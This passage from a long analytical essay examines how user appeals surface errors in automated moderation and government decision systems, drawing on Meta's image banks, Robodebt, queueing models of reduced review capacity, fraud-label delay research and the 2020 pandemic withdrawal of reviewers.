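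After the Board took the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and cancelled the strikes and restrictions that came with them. It had good reason to do so without waiting for more appeals. Selective verification mattered little here, because the same banked picture had triggered every removal. The decisions on the 210 restored copies were therefore strong evidence about the copies nobody had appealed. (A caption can change what a picture means, so a few copies may have deserved removal for other reasons.)

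The total number of removals remains secret. Meta verified it for the Board but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of Meta's matching systems. If people had appealed at the 9.5% rate that Facebook later reported for content removals in the EU, 215 appeals would mean about 2,300 removals. The true figure could be very different, but the Board considered it significant even for a company of Meta's size.

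### What Meta built in response

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked items that attract many appeals, many of them successful. It also recommended that Meta limit the time between flagging an item for review and removing it from the bank if it is found not to violate policy, and that Meta publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first recommendation in part. Different teams run different banks, so Meta said it would introduce changes gradually. Most banks already had alerts for unusual rises in appeals. When an alert identifies an innocent item, staff delete it from the enforcement bank and add it to an "ignore" bank so the software doesn't remove it again.

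Meta also described three newer tools:

- An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Staff then review the item.
- A "hygiene sweep", which was in early testing, uses appeals to look for patterns in the causes of wrong removals.
- A diagnostic tool distinguishes technical faults, such as a bad match, from human ones, such as a reviewer adding the wrong picture.

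The circuit breaker could find errors that the alerts miss. Suppose a mistaken entry removes 20 copies of a picture a month and 10% of the affected users appeal. Two appeals a month will never look like a spike, but a count of successful appeals since the entry was added could reach five within three months. But if the reviewers who granted those appeals were wrong, a pause would also protect real violations. Counting only successful appeals makes the tool harder to abuse, because a group that floods Meta with complaints also has to persuade reviewers. The tool can't help with banks whose removals users can't appeal.

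Meta said that teams for some established banks extract items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. It promised to develop standards for the other banks but did not commit to one deadline for all of them. It declined to publish error rates for banks on the grounds that a later enforcement step may correct an earlier mistake, so the figures could mislead without context. The precision figures it began publishing in December 2025 are averages for each platform, so one badly run bank would barely affect them.

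The Oversight Board returned to the issue in June 2025 in *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, which concerned symbols that hate groups use but that also have innocent meanings. The Board acknowledged that Meta had responded to the cartoon case by building a system for detecting spikes, and asked for a similar one for symbols. It also found that Meta did not collect detailed enough data on its enforcement against them. Without such data, Meta would struggle to link a wrong removal to the symbol that caused it.

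Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) replied that the existing system already covered symbols stored in its banks. Meta had recently improved the system to detect when a banked item starts matching a growing amount of innocent content, so that staff can review the item. This may not be enough for symbols, because a bank entry usually represents one picture, while the same rune can appear in thousands of photographs, each with its own hash. Wrong removals of those photographs might never cluster under any single entry. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta still listed the recommendation as in progress and said its work on extra guidance for symbols was at an early stage.

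### Reversals as training labels

A classifier has no entry to delete, so engineers repair it by changing the threshold or by retraining the model on examples that people have labelled as violating or innocent. A reversal can supply such a label. If a reviewer finds that a post the model scored at 0.91 is innocent, the post is a particularly useful example because the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

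Reversals can also help the operator choose a threshold. Suppose reviewers reverse 2% of removals that scored between 0.85 and 0.90, but only 0.2% of those that scored above 0.95. The operator might raise the threshold to 0.90, accepting that it will miss more violations.

Both methods can mislead if the labels come only from people who appealed. For example, a platform might remove 10,000 posts in each of two languages, with 10% of the removals in each being mistakes. Wronged users appeal ten times as often in language A as in B. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong removals that users appeal and, for simplicity, never reverse a correct one.

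| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong removals appealed | 200 | 20 |
| Reversals | 160 | 16 |
| Reversal share | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Wrong removals never reversed | 840 | 984 |

An operator that used the reversal share as its error rate would conclude that the system worked ten times better in language B. With an error budget of 1%, it might raise the threshold for A and leave B alone, or even lower the threshold for B to catch more violations. Lowering it would cause more wrong removals in B, and few of the additional users affected would appeal.

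Retraining could widen the gap. The model would receive 160 corrected examples in A and only 16 in B. If the engineers also treated every unreversed removal as a confirmed violation, they would mislabel 984 innocent posts in B, and the model would learn to remove similar ones. It is safer to treat removals that nobody appealed as unlabelled.

If the operator knew how often wronged users appealed in each language, it could correct the imbalance by giving each reversal in B ten times the weight of one in A. But it rarely knows this, and weighting can't correct for a group that never appeals. A random audit of 500 removals in each language would find about 50 mistakes in each.

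Appeals data would be biased in another way even if everyone appealed. Reversed removals only add examples of innocent content, so retraining on them alone would tend to make the model more lenient. To balance them, engineers also need examples of violations the system missed, which they can get from user reports and audits of content left up.

The labels may also be wrong. In the earlier example with 67,500 appeals, reviewers who misjudged 10% of cases upheld 2,000 wrong actions. Those posts have now been judged violations twice, so engineers might trust these labels more than most. Reversals granted out of goodwill cause the opposite problem by labelling real violations as innocent.

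Meta reported in late 2025 that it had reviewed the training data for the classifiers used to detect dangerous organisations in videos. The review examined whether the data covered enough languages, dialects, regions and conflicts, and Meta said it had worked to fill gaps it had identified earlier. That should help with languages that have too few examples, but it would not by itself reveal that many of the examples in a language are mislabelled.

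### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, hundreds of rulings pointed to the same fault, but the government kept using the faulty method for years. The scheme used people's annual income from tax records to calculate their fortnightly earnings and automatically issued notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads the income over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The person therefore appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while reporting no income, and the system calculates a debt that does not exist.

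The government piloted the robodebt scheme in 2015, launched its online platform in September 2016 and ended the scheme in June 2020, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

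People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme counted 431 cases, beginning in 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. The department's method therefore failed in 79% of these 545 cases. (A government minister gave a slightly lower count of 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.)

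Some of the rulings went beyond individual debts. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. According to the minister, who belonged to a later government and was criticising political opponents, the government of the day neither appealed against these decisions nor changed its method. The scheme continued for more than three years after Carney's first ruling.

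Each successful challenge helped the person who brought it, but the scheme otherwise continued unchanged. Even if each of the 431 rulings concerned a different person, there was only one ruling for roughly every 880 people from whom the government wrongly took money. Others with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about the rulings, because the tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions.

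The New Daily reports that the head of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, though the staff also had other work. But nobody needed to read every decision. If someone had recorded the reason for each loss in a searchable field, a simple count would have shown that income averaging was among the most common reasons.

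Better records might still not have been enough. The government had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and went ahead without changing the law. Senior officials would have learned from the tribunal's rulings something they already had reason to suspect. In the cartoon case, by contrast, Meta had no obvious reason to keep the picture in its bank, and outside attention was enough to get it removed.

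The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended ways to bring individual rulings to the attention of the people who run a scheme. It said that Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, should identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. The Department of Social Services should do the same for its secretary, who heads the department. The report also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security. It proposed that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

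The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted all 56 recommendations that it counted, some of them only in principle. If agencies carry them out, officials will find it harder to claim they did not know about adverse rulings. But the recommendations on tribunal cases set no deadline for acting on a ruling, whereas the Oversight Board had asked Meta to set one for its banks. Another recommendation would generally suspend recovery of a debt while the person disputes it, but would not stop the agency from sending out more debts calculated the same way.

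## What happens to the queue when review capacity is cut

An appeal reveals an error only after someone reviews the appeal, so an operator with fewer reviewers finds fewer errors even if just as many people appeal. Employees quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* said layoffs in 2026 shrank some of Meta's moderation teams by half or two thirds.

### How a backlog forms

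Whether a queue stays short depends on utilisation, the share of review capacity that incoming cases take up. Below 100%, reviewers have some spare time and can catch up after a busy day. As utilisation approaches 100%, the spare time disappears and waits rise steeply. In the simplest queueing model, which treats all the reviewers as one fast worker and lets appeals arrive at random, the average time from filing to decision is

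1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If 24,000 appeals arrive each month and reviewers can handle 25,000, the average time from filing to decision is a thousandth of a month, or about 44 minutes. If capacity falls by less than 4%, to 24,100, the average rises to a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours.

Facebook researchers found a similar effect in a more realistic simulation. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) modelled giving an extra queue to a team in Texas with 1,660 hours of reviewing time. The extra queue increased the team's work by only 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, but it raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time to complete a case from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

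Above 100%, reviewers never catch up. In the running example, people file 24,000 appeals a month. If the operator cuts capacity to 6,000 reviews and reviewers take the oldest appeals first, then after *t* months

backlog = (24,000 − 6,000) × *t* = 18,000 × *t*

wait for a new appeal = backlog ÷ 6,000 = 3 × *t* months

Each month therefore adds three months to the wait. After six months the backlog is 108,000, and someone who appeals then will wait 18 months for a decision.

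Restoring the old capacity of 24,000 reviews a month would not clear this backlog. Reviewers would only keep pace with new appeals, each of which would still wait four and a half months. Clearing the backlog within six months would take 42,000 reviews a month.

### Doubled errors and fewer reversals

The next table uses the earlier formulas to show what happens if the error rate doubles to 10% after the cut and reviewers draw their 6,000 cases at random from each month's new appeals.

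| Per month | Before the cut | After the cut | After the cut, with doubled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 24,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| Reviews | 24,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Reversals | 4,380 | 1,095 | 1,791 |
| Overturn rate | 18% | 18% | 30% |
| Wrong actions left uncorrected | 46,000 | 49,000 | 98,300 |

The system makes twice as many mistakes in the last column as in the first, but reversals are 59% lower, a drop that a manager could mistake for progress. With the old capacity of 24,000 reviews a month, reviewers would have reversed about 7,170 actions.

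Cutting review capacity also weakens the lower bound on wrong actions. With only 6,000 reviews a month, reversals can't prove a breach of any error budget above 0.6%, even if every action is wrong.

The overturn rate rises from 18% to 30%. A random sample of 6,000 appeals is large enough to measure the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the operator could spot the change in the first month if it looked at the rate instead of the number of overturns.

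Smaller faults are harder to spot. The mistaken bank entry in the earlier example, which drew two appeals a month, could reach five successful appeals within three months. If reviewers see only a quarter of the appeals, reaching five will take about ten months, and the software will keep removing innocent copies in the meantime.

### Ways to run an overloaded queue

Reviewers rarely draw appeals at random. An operator can handle an overloaded queue in several other ways, and each affects the signal differently. In the table below, the error rate doubles six months after the cut, and the arrows show the monthly figures just before and after the doubling.

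| Choice | Reversals | Overturn rate | Time until the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from new appeals | 1,095 → 1,791 | 18% → 30% | Within a month |
| First come, first served | 1,095 → 1,095 | 18% → 18% | 18 months |
| Strongest cases first | 4,020 → 4,800 | 67% → 80% | Within a month, if the ranking recognises the fault |
| Most serious harms first | 1,095 → 1,095 | 18% → 18% | Never, if the fault affects minor cases |
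| Appeals expire after a month | 1,095 → 1,791 | 18% → 30% | About a month |
| No appeals | 0 → 0 | None | Never |
| Automatic review with shared errors | 1,380 → 1,360 | 5.8% → 4.9% | Never |
| Fewer actions (threshold of 0.95) | 553 → 927 | 9% → 15% | Within a month, with a random draw |

Deciding appeals in the order they arrive gives the operator old information, although it seems the fairest rule. When the errors double, reviewers still have 108,000 earlier appeals to decide, so they see nothing unusual for the next 18 months. If the errors had doubled a year after the cut, the delay would have been three years. Drawing at random from the whole backlog helps only a little, because old appeals greatly outnumber new ones. The overturn rate in the first month would be about 21%.

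The delay does not bias the overturn rate, however. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes lag from bias for predictive models in general. If neither the model nor the true answer affects which labels arrive or when, a measurement based on those labels is only late. Otherwise, it can also be biased.

**Reviewing the strongest cases first** introduces that bias, but it helps the most people. The figures in the table assume a perfect ranking. Before errors double, reviewers see all 5,000 appeals against wrong actions and 1,000 others. They make 4,020 reversals, almost as many as before the cut, with a quarter of the work. When errors double, there are 10,000 appeals against wrong actions, but reviewers can still decide only 6,000, so reversals rise by just 19%.

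A real ranking would also contain mistakes. If it relied on the classifier's scores, an innocent post scored at 0.99 would look like a clear violation and go to the bottom of the queue. Reviewers would then miss the classifier's most confident errors.

**Putting the most serious harms first** is a common approach to moderation. *How We Review Content*, by Facebook managers King and Gotimer, explains that the company stopped reviewing reported content in chronological order and began to rank it by how fast it was spreading, how harmful it was and how likely it was to break the rules. For appeals, severity would mean the harm a wrong action does to the user. For example, TSPA's *User Appeals* notes that penalties can severely hamper a business.

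Suppose 6,000 of the monthly appeals concern account bans and the rest concern single posts. If reviewers handle bans first, they never reach the appeals about posts. A fault in post removals can then double the overall error rate without changing any figure the reviewers produce.

Makhijani and colleagues warned that a low-priority queue can starve in this way if its reviewers can also work on more important ones. They compared a strict ranking with a rule that reserved 40% of assignments for a less important group of queues, measuring the harm that reviews prevented relative to the effort. The strict ranking did better at low capacity and the reserved share did better at higher capacity, so an operator has the strongest reason to starve its minor queues when it has the fewest reviewers.

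Facebook has also tested a compromise in simulations, adding points to a case's priority the longer it waits. Giving waiting time more weight reduced missed deadlines but slowed the handling of urgent cases. When there are four times as many appeals as reviewers can handle, no weighting can get them all reviewed.

Letting old appeals expire keeps the information from reviews current. With a one-month limit, reviewers decide about a quarter of the appeals and the rest lapse. The decided appeals are close to a random sample as long as expiry is unrelated to the merits. But before the errors double, about 3,750 wronged users a month lose their appeals without a review.

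The published overturn rate also depends on how the operator counts expired appeals. If it counts them as rejections, the rate drops from 18% to 4.6% when the limit takes effect and reaches only 6.4% after the errors double. Anyone comparing the rates before and after the limit would conclude that enforcement had become far more accurate.

Meta has let user reports, which ask it to remove content, expire. The company told the Oversight Board that it automatically closes a report if nobody has reviewed it within 48 hours. In 2023, a user reported a Syrian post three times, and Meta closed all three reports without human review.

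Such emergency measures can also outlast the emergency. Meta began closing some reviews automatically in early 2020 to reduce reviewers' workload during the pandemic. Years later, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, Meta used the same pandemic policies to close a user's appeal against its decision to leave up a post containing false claims.

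Closing appeals altogether removes the queue, but also the evidence of mistakes that appeals provide. Closing only some appeals is harder to notice and can even improve the published figures. Facebook users in the EU won appeals under the fraud rules more often than appeals overall. A platform with similar figures could lower its overturn rate by refusing fraud appeals, without correcting any more mistakes.

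**Automatic review** can decide every appeal on the day it arrives. If the software detected mistakes as well as people do and its own errors were independent of the first system's, the operator would see all 8,360 reversals immediately. The table shows a worse case, in which the software shares the first system's errors and so detects only a fifth of the existing mistakes and none of the new ones. When the first system's errors double, 5,000 more valid appeals arrive each month and the software rejects them all, so reversals stay almost the same and the overturn rate falls.

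TSPA says that platforms often limit automation in appeals to setting priorities, deciding the least important cases and rejecting appeals from people who have abused the system, because appeals are meant to catch errors made elsewhere. Meta may be automating more of the process. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, says that AI increasingly decides which accounts Meta bans and also handles the appeals. It reports that Meta, citing fraud and deception, marked for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson, an English teacher with almost a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and allowed no further review.

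A Meta spokesman replied that the company's older AI tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. In March 2026, Meta said that people would continue to "play a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. That phrase doesn't specify how many of those appeals a person reads.

**Taking fewer actions** is the only choice on the list that prevents mistakes. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 in the running example cuts wrong actions to 12,000 a month but doubles missed violations. Users would still file about 13,000 appeals, more than twice what the reviewers could decide. The operator also needs a new baseline for the overturn rate. If the error rate at the higher threshold doubled from 2% to 4%, the overturn rate would reach 15%, which would look reassuring if compared with the old 18%.

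### People who stop appealing

Long waits also change who appeals. In the earlier example from Shavell's argument, a wrongly banned owner with a 60% chance of winning back a €40 account was willing to appeal at a cost of €10. If the account will be worth only €10 to its owner after an 18-month wait, the expected gain falls from €24 to €6, which is less than the cost of appealing, so the owner doesn't appeal.

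This can make an overloaded queue appear to recover. If monthly appeals fall from 28,000 to 6,000 because most people see no point in appealing, the backlog stops growing. A dashboard would show reviewers keeping up, although about four fifths of the people who would have appealed have given up.

The overturn rate remains a reliable sign of the error rate only if long waits make wronged users and rule-breakers give up equally often. Suppose long waits cut the appeal rate for wrong actions from 10% to 4%, while rule-breakers still appeal 2% of the time (a spammer might file appeals automatically). With an error rate of 10%, the operator receives 22,000 appeals, and reviewers would reverse 16% of a random sample of them. They reversed 18% when the error rate was 5%, so the overturn rate would fall even though the error rate had doubled.

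It is uncertain how strongly people react to long waits. TSPA reports that users in experiments and focus groups were reluctant to complete complex appeals, partly because they doubted anyone would listen. But anger can also motivate people. Infobae reported that more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain account suspensions and let humans review appeals, though engineers can't use the signatures to identify which bans were wrong.

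### Fewer and later labels

Reviews also produce the labelled examples that engineers use to train and test classifiers. King and Gotimer wrote that Facebook's AI needs large amounts of training data from its review teams, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that experts will remain in charge of training and evaluating the AI. In the running example, the cut reduces the operator's labels from 24,000 a month to 6,000. Groups that seldom appeal could almost disappear from the data. In the earlier comparison of two languages, reversals in language B would drop from 16 to 4.

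*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which software chooses which posts reviewers see, only those posts receive labels, and a busier queue delays the labels. Each review therefore settles one case and also improves the software's decisions on later ones. The paper shows that a rule that ignores this improvement can use reviewers inefficiently. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it probably overstates the value of each label.

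Payment-fraud researchers have measured the effects of scarce and late labels. Banks' classifiers scan card transactions and flag the most suspicious. Investigators phone some of the cardholders and label those transactions as genuine or fraudulent. Most other labels arrive much later, when a customer disputes a charge or enough time passes for the bank to assume it was genuine.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) simulated this process on real European transactions. In their larger dataset, customers made about 160,000 transactions a day, of which about 304 were fraudulent. Investigators could check 100 alerts a day, and all other labels arrived after seven days. The researchers measured alert precision, the share of those 100 alerts that were really fraud:

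| Training data | Alert precision |
|---|---|
| Investigators' labels from the past 7 days (about 700 alerts) | 60.9% |
| All transactions from 16 earlier days, with labels at least a week old | 54.0% |
| Both, pooled into one training set | 56.3% |
| Both, in two separate classifiers with averaged scores | 69.7% |

About 700 recent labels were more useful than some 2.6 million older ones. This is partly because they were recent, and partly because investigators mostly label suspicious transactions, which are the ones the classifier has to rank.

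A later study, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), isolated the effect of delay better by comparing a classifier trained on week-old labels with an ideal one that received every label immediately. The delay lowered alert precision from 63% to 57% in data from 2014–15, and from 58% to 50% in data from 2013. When investigators checked 300 cards a day instead of 100, the best system's score rose from 40% to 48%. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which the researchers adjusted for days with fewer fraudulent cards than checks.

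The researchers also tried to correct for the fact that investigators see only suspicious transactions. They used a standard method that gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unchecked ones. It lowered the alert precision of a classifier trained on investigators' labels from 73% to 68% in the newer data and to 59% in the older. The same method worked when the researchers replaced the investigators' choices with a random selection of transactions above €500. Reweighting a biased set of appeals could likewise make an operator's classifier less precise.

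Wrong removals in content moderation are harder to discover than missed fraud in card payments. A cardholder who loses money has a good reason to complain, so the bank eventually learns about many of the frauds it missed. But if nobody appeals or audits a wrong removal, the platform never learns that it was wrong.

### Drift that goes unnoticed

Classifiers also become less accurate as the world changes, a problem engineers call drift. To test how label delay affects this, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues created ten artificial streams of transactions, each with a sudden change in the middle, by joining data from nonconsecutive months. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% after the change for a classifier trained on delayed labels, and by 7.7% for one that also used investigators' recent labels.

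Engineers can detect some drift without labels by watching incoming data, such as a sudden increase in posts in one language. But *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that monitoring without labels can detect only changes in the inputs. Suppose a platform starts allowing a type of joke it used to remove, but nobody updates the classifier. Users post as many of these jokes as before and the classifier gives them the same scores, so the monitoring shows nothing unusual. Every removal of such a joke is now a mistake, and only a person who applies the new rule will notice.

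Deng (2026) proved in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no procedure can guarantee a system's current error rate from past labels without some assumption about how quickly the rate changes. The proof uses two hypothetical cases with identical records up to today. The recent actions whose labels have not arrived are all right in one case and all wrong in the other. An operator cannot tell from the records which case it is in.

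Deng then measured how much value audit results lose as they age. In Deng's system, software may act alone only where random audits show that its error rate is below a set limit. On a dataset of online purchases, the software could handle 84.4% of transactions if error rates never changed, but only 5.4% if error rates might rise each day by 2.5% of the limit. The audits were often about two weeks old, so the system had to allow for an increase of more than a third of the limit.

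Delays also had a large effect. In a test on card payments with a 10% audit rate, there was enough evidence to automate some decisions 25.4% of the time when labels arrived immediately, but only 2.9% of the time when they took seven hours. The test covered only 24 hours, which made a seven-hour delay unusually damaging. Auditing too few cases could also create more work for staff, because the system had less evidence to justify automated decisions. Staff had to review 27.0% of all cases when 5% of the online purchases were audited, compared with 23.2% when 10% were audited.

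Reusing older labels can partly make up for a shortage of new ones. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) found that fraud classifiers improved by up to 22% on a combined measure of precision and recall when engineers kept a limited amount of older data as well as the latest batch. But older examples are more likely to reflect rules or behaviour that have since changed.

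Late labels also slow recovery from a suspected problem. In a simulation with medical images, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) found that a system detected a sudden change after about 20 steps whether labels were immediate or 100 steps late. Recovery took 54 steps with immediate labels and 78 with late ones, because the system had to stay in a cautious mode until it could confirm it was working properly again. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer at financial institutions, which also test software changes extensively before using them.

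## What happened when reviewers were withdrawn

Several operators suddenly lost most of their reviewers in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to send people home. YouTube kept its appeals open and assigned more staff to them, while Facebook and Instagram often could not offer appeals. Because the pandemic caused the shortage, rather than a change in the software's accuracy, the episode is close to a natural experiment on the capacity cut calculated in the previous section. It is a rough one, because both companies also changed their software in those months, and lockdowns probably changed what people posted.

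The table compares the first and second quarters of 2020:

| Service and rules | Removals | Appeals | Restored | Restored ÷ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all videos | roughly 6 million → 11.4 million | 165,941 → 325,439 | 41,000 → 161,000 | 0.7% → 1.4% |
| Instagram, terrorism | 440,600 → 388,800 | 8,100 → 0 | 690 → 70 | 0.16% → 0.02% |
| Facebook, terrorism | 6.3 million → 8.7 million | 180,100 → apparently 0 | 199,200 → 533,000 | 3.2% → 6.1% |

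YouTube's removal figures come from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), its appeal figures from MyJoyOnline (2020) and its restoration figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The first-quarter total is an estimate based on YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. The Facebook and Instagram figures come from a chart that Meta, then called Facebook, published in August 2020, and from an analysis of it by EFF, a US digital rights group. YouTube's restorations all followed appeals, while Facebook's and Instagram's include items restored without one.

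### YouTube's wider net

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software usually flagged a video and a person then decided whether to remove it. Each quarter, reviewers decided that millions of flagged videos should stay up, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the company withdrew reviewers, it therefore lost mainly people who prevented wrongful removals, rather than people who reversed them.

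YouTube considered removing only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. It instead let the software remove videos by itself, knowing that some of them would not break its rules, and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

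YouTube expected more appeals and assigned extra resources to them. Appeals and removals both doubled, so the appeal rate stayed just under 3%. The overturn rate also doubled, from 25% to 50%, which roughly quadrupled the number of reinstated videos.

For every 1,000 removals, successful appeals rose from about 7 to 14, while unsuccessful ones fell from about 21 to 14. A drop in accuracy alone would explain the rise in successful appeals but probably not the fall in unsuccessful ones. Unless a very large share of removals had become wrong, there would still have been almost as many rule-breakers per 1,000 removals, and they would have filed almost as many unsuccessful appeals.

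A likely reason for the drop is that YouTube stopped issuing strikes for most videos that no person had reviewed. Losing a video without a strike does less damage to a channel, so creators had less reason to appeal. If wronged creators and rule-breakers both became about a third less likely to appeal, the error rate would have had to triple, not just double, to produce twice as many successful appeals per removal, assuming reviewers were no more lenient than before. The mix of removed videos also changed, with child safety replacing spam as the most common reason for removal, and the people affected may have been more or less likely to appeal.

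A change in how Google counts appeals could also explain part of the rise in the overturn rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against measures other than video removal, such as age restrictions. If the first-quarter total still included some of these appeals, 25% understates the earlier overturn rate. But the change in counting cannot explain the fourfold increase in reinstated videos.

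YouTube's figures can't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because the company chose to remove content more broadly at the same time. They do show that appeals can reveal worsening enforcement within one quarter when enough people are available to decide them. The decision on strikes also limited the damage. Channel removals stayed at around 2 million, so many more creators don't seem to have lost their channels because of the additional mistakes.

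### Instagram without appeals

Facebook's head of integrity, Guy Rosen, explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that users whose posts were removed could still say they disagreed. Staff looked at many of these cases and restored some posts, but the company could not always offer a proper appeal. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook had told users in July that "we likely won't review content a second time".

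Instagram recorded no appeals under any of the ten sets of rules in the report. For alleged terrorist content, restorations fell by 90% while removals fell by only 12%, probably because Instagram had stopped deciding appeals. Using the reversal share as a measure of accuracy would instead imply that Instagram became almost nine times more accurate just as it lost its reviewers.

We can estimate how many corrections were lost. In the first quarter, 500 of the 690 restorations followed an appeal. At the same rate per removal, about 440 restorations would have followed an appeal in the second quarter. Restorations without an appeal also fell, from 190 to 70, so Instagram did not make up for the missing appeals by finding more mistakes itself.

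The gap was larger under the rules on child nudity and sexual exploitation. EFF counted 16,200 successful appeals in the first quarter and only 10 restorations in the second. Removals had roughly halved, to 479,400, but at the earlier rate users would still have won nearly 8,000 appeals. Wrongly removing a family photograph under these rules also leaves its owner under suspicion of a serious crime.

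These estimates assume that the mix of cases and the software's accuracy stayed the same. Neither is certain, and without appeals, Instagram had lost one of its ways of checking.

### The 533,000 posts that Facebook restored anyway

Facebook's own figures suggest that it can find errors without appeals. In the second quarter, the platform restored 533,000 items it had removed as terrorist content and another 135,000 it had removed under its rules on organised hate, all without an appeal. Gizmodo found no sign that Facebook had processed any appeals in either category. EFF contrasted Instagram with Facebook, "where appeals were allowed", but it also reported that users' appeals had not triggered the 533,000 restorations, so appeals can't explain the difference between the two platforms.

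Facebook could have found so many items to restore in several ways. Meta says it restores content after appeals, when it identifies a problem itself, or when circumstances change. It may have discovered a few harmless pictures in its matching banks and restored every copy. Some restorations may have started with users who pressed the button to disagree, if Facebook did not count that as an appeal. Its chart gives only totals, so the 533,000 restorations could have come from a few underlying errors or many.

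Facebook was already restoring content this way before the pandemic. In the first quarter it restored 199,200 items of alleged terrorist content, more than the 180,100 that users appealed.

Most plausibly, Facebook could still find mistakes that shared a cause. Finding one isolated misjudgment, however, does not lead to the next. Instagram, which belonged to the same company, restored only 70 items in the same category, so having the means to search for errors evidently did not guarantee finding them.

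Appeals can also help when many errors share a cause. *Integrity Reports Q2 2024* (Meta, 2024) notes a rise in appeals after a bug made Facebook enforce its spam rules too widely. In spring 2020, a similar bug would have produced very little extra activity in the appeals queue.

### Violations that went unaddressed

Losing reviewers also left more harmful material online. Rosen wrote that Facebook relied heavily on people to judge content about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation, and to help improve the tools that find copies of it. With fewer reviewers, automatic removals could therefore fall too.

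Between the first and second quarters of 2020, actions against suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram and from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook. Rosen attributed both declines to the shortage of reviewers and said that the remaining staff had concentrated on the most harmful cases. This explanation fits Instagram better than Facebook. Facebook had taken 5 million such actions in the last quarter of 2019, and about four fifths of its decline from that level came before the second quarter. Reviewers had been away for only the last part of March by then.

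Elsewhere, software more than offset the drop in human enforcement. Facebook's actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million as the company extended its automated tools to more languages. Without appeals, nobody could tell from the published figures how many of the additional 12.9 million actions were mistakes.

That quarter, Facebook also could not estimate prevalence (the share of views) for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity. Rosen said removing harmful content had taken priority over measurement. Actions against violent and graphic content on Facebook meanwhile fell from 25.4 million to 15.1 million. Users may have posted less of it or the system may have missed more, and a prevalence estimate would have helped to distinguish the two.

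### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Nobody later reviewed all the platform removals that users had not appealed. The US state of Michigan did something close to this with its accusations of unemployment fraud, so its case is unusually informative.

In 2012 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency laid off 432 employees, about a third of its workforce (Michigan Public, 2012). Many were temporary staff hired during the Great Recession, according to DeSantis (2013) in *Employers*. The cut partly reflected a lower workload, but it still left the agency shorthanded. Its director admitted to state senators that, because of the layoffs, he had told staff to skip fraud hearings with less than $15,000 at stake. He withdrew the instruction in 2013.

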